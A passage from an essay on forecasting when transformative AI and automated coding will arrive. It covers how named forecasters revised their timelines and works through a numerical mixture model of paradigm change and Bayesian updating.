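The model's developers adjust its results to account for what it leaves out. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities for automated coding, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the chance that automated coding has not arrived by 2035. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown errors, and his 90th percentile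 from 2062 to 2085. His final range ran from 2027 to 2085, about five years before the median and more than fifty after it. Nobody can tell how much of these adjustments accounts for a missing paradigm and how much for bugs or a shortage of data.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up that large by November.

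They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously estimated a 50% chance of one before 2029. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. With a total speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.2, so the revision relies heavily on a very uncertain number.

### A worked example with two routes

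An explicit mixture shows what a possible change of paradigm does to a forecast. The numbers here are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough and produce transformative AI by the end of 2030. Otherwise the world needs a new method. Each independent direction of research finds one at a constant rate of 5% a year, starting at the end of 2026, and the new method then takes three more years to develop. With n directions, the chance of arrival within t years of the end of 2026, for t of four or more, is

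P(t) = 0.6 + 0.4 · (1 − e^(−0.05·n·(t − 3)))

At the end of 2035, t is 9, so somebody has to find the method within the first six years. One direction has a 26% chance of doing so, which makes the overall probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 70%. Four directions together have a 70% chance, which makes it 88%.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | One direction | Four independent directions |
|---|---|---|
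| 2030 | 62% | 67% |
| 2035 | 70% | 88% |
| 2040 | 77% | 96% |
| 2050 | 86% | 99% |

The number of directions hardly changes the median date if present methods have a 60% chance of sufficing, spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030. The median is April 2030 with one direction and March 2030 with four, but the 90th percentile falls from 2057 to late 2036. Two forecasters could therefore report nearly the same median and disagree widely about whether the world might still be waiting in 2050. If the chance were 40%, the median would also change, from August 2033 with one direction to December 2030 with four.

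The benefit of four directions depends on how much effort each one adds. If they share the money and researchers that one direction would have had, and each finds a method at a quarter of the rate, the combined rate is still 5% a year and the chance by 2035 stays at 70%. The real benefit is probably between none and what four fully funded directions would give. Research often has diminishing returns, so four small teams may together find more than a single large team would. If the rate of discovery grew with the square root of effort, four directions sharing a fixed budget would reach 78%. New companies such as Sutskever's also bring in new money, though they compete with the leading laboratories for people and chips.

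Directions can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that a common obstacle, such as a lack of suitable hardware, blocks all four, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance a year of finding a method. The average rate per direction is still 5%, but the chance by 2035 falls from 88% to 78%, and it cannot rise above 80% while the obstacle lasts. Such an obstacle is plausible, since deep learning was held back for a long time by the lack of fast graphics processors. LeCun's and Silver's neural networks might also share an obstacle with the language models they are meant to replace.

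The mixture also shows how a forecaster should revise. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the chance that present methods suffice falls from 60% to 43%. With one direction, the median then moves from April 2030 to September 2032, more than the two years that have passed. With four, it moves only from March to November 2030. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2030 either, present methods are ruled out, and the median jumps to late 2044 with one direction but only to mid-2034 with four. A forecaster who watches the rivals can do better, because the three years of development give warning. For example, the new DNA sequencing machines were on sale before sequencing costs began to fall faster.

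Forecasts should respond to news about progress as well as to the passage of time. Suppose that AI trends have a 90% chance of staying on pace over the next year if present methods suffice, and a 45% chance if they do not. A year on pace then raises the probability that present methods suffice from 60% to 75%, while a clear slowdown lowers it to 21%. With one research direction, the chance of arrival by 2035 becomes 81% after a year on pace and 42% after a slowdown. With four, it becomes 92% or 76%. Forecasters who expect the present trend to continue should therefore expect mostly small revisions towards earlier dates and an occasional large revision towards later dates. Revisions towards later dates should be much smaller in a field with several real alternatives.

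*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that forecasters generally moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone in its sample who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. It notes that good Bayesians, who update their probabilities consistently on evidence, shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Several revisions in the same direction can happen by chance or because one real development keeps surprising everyone, but a reversal within months suggests that some forecasters overreacted to slow progress in 2025.

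*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4, based on measurements. He also cut the task length he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, based on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

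Evidence should move a forecast most when its probability depends strongly on whether present methods are enough. Another record in mathematics is now likely either way. If its chance is 95% when present methods suffice and 85% when they do not, it raises a 60% probability that they suffice to only 63%. If a language model learned an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, and the chances of this were 60% and 20% respectively, the same 60% would rise to 82%. Most of the measures that forecasters now extrapolate are closer to the mathematics record.
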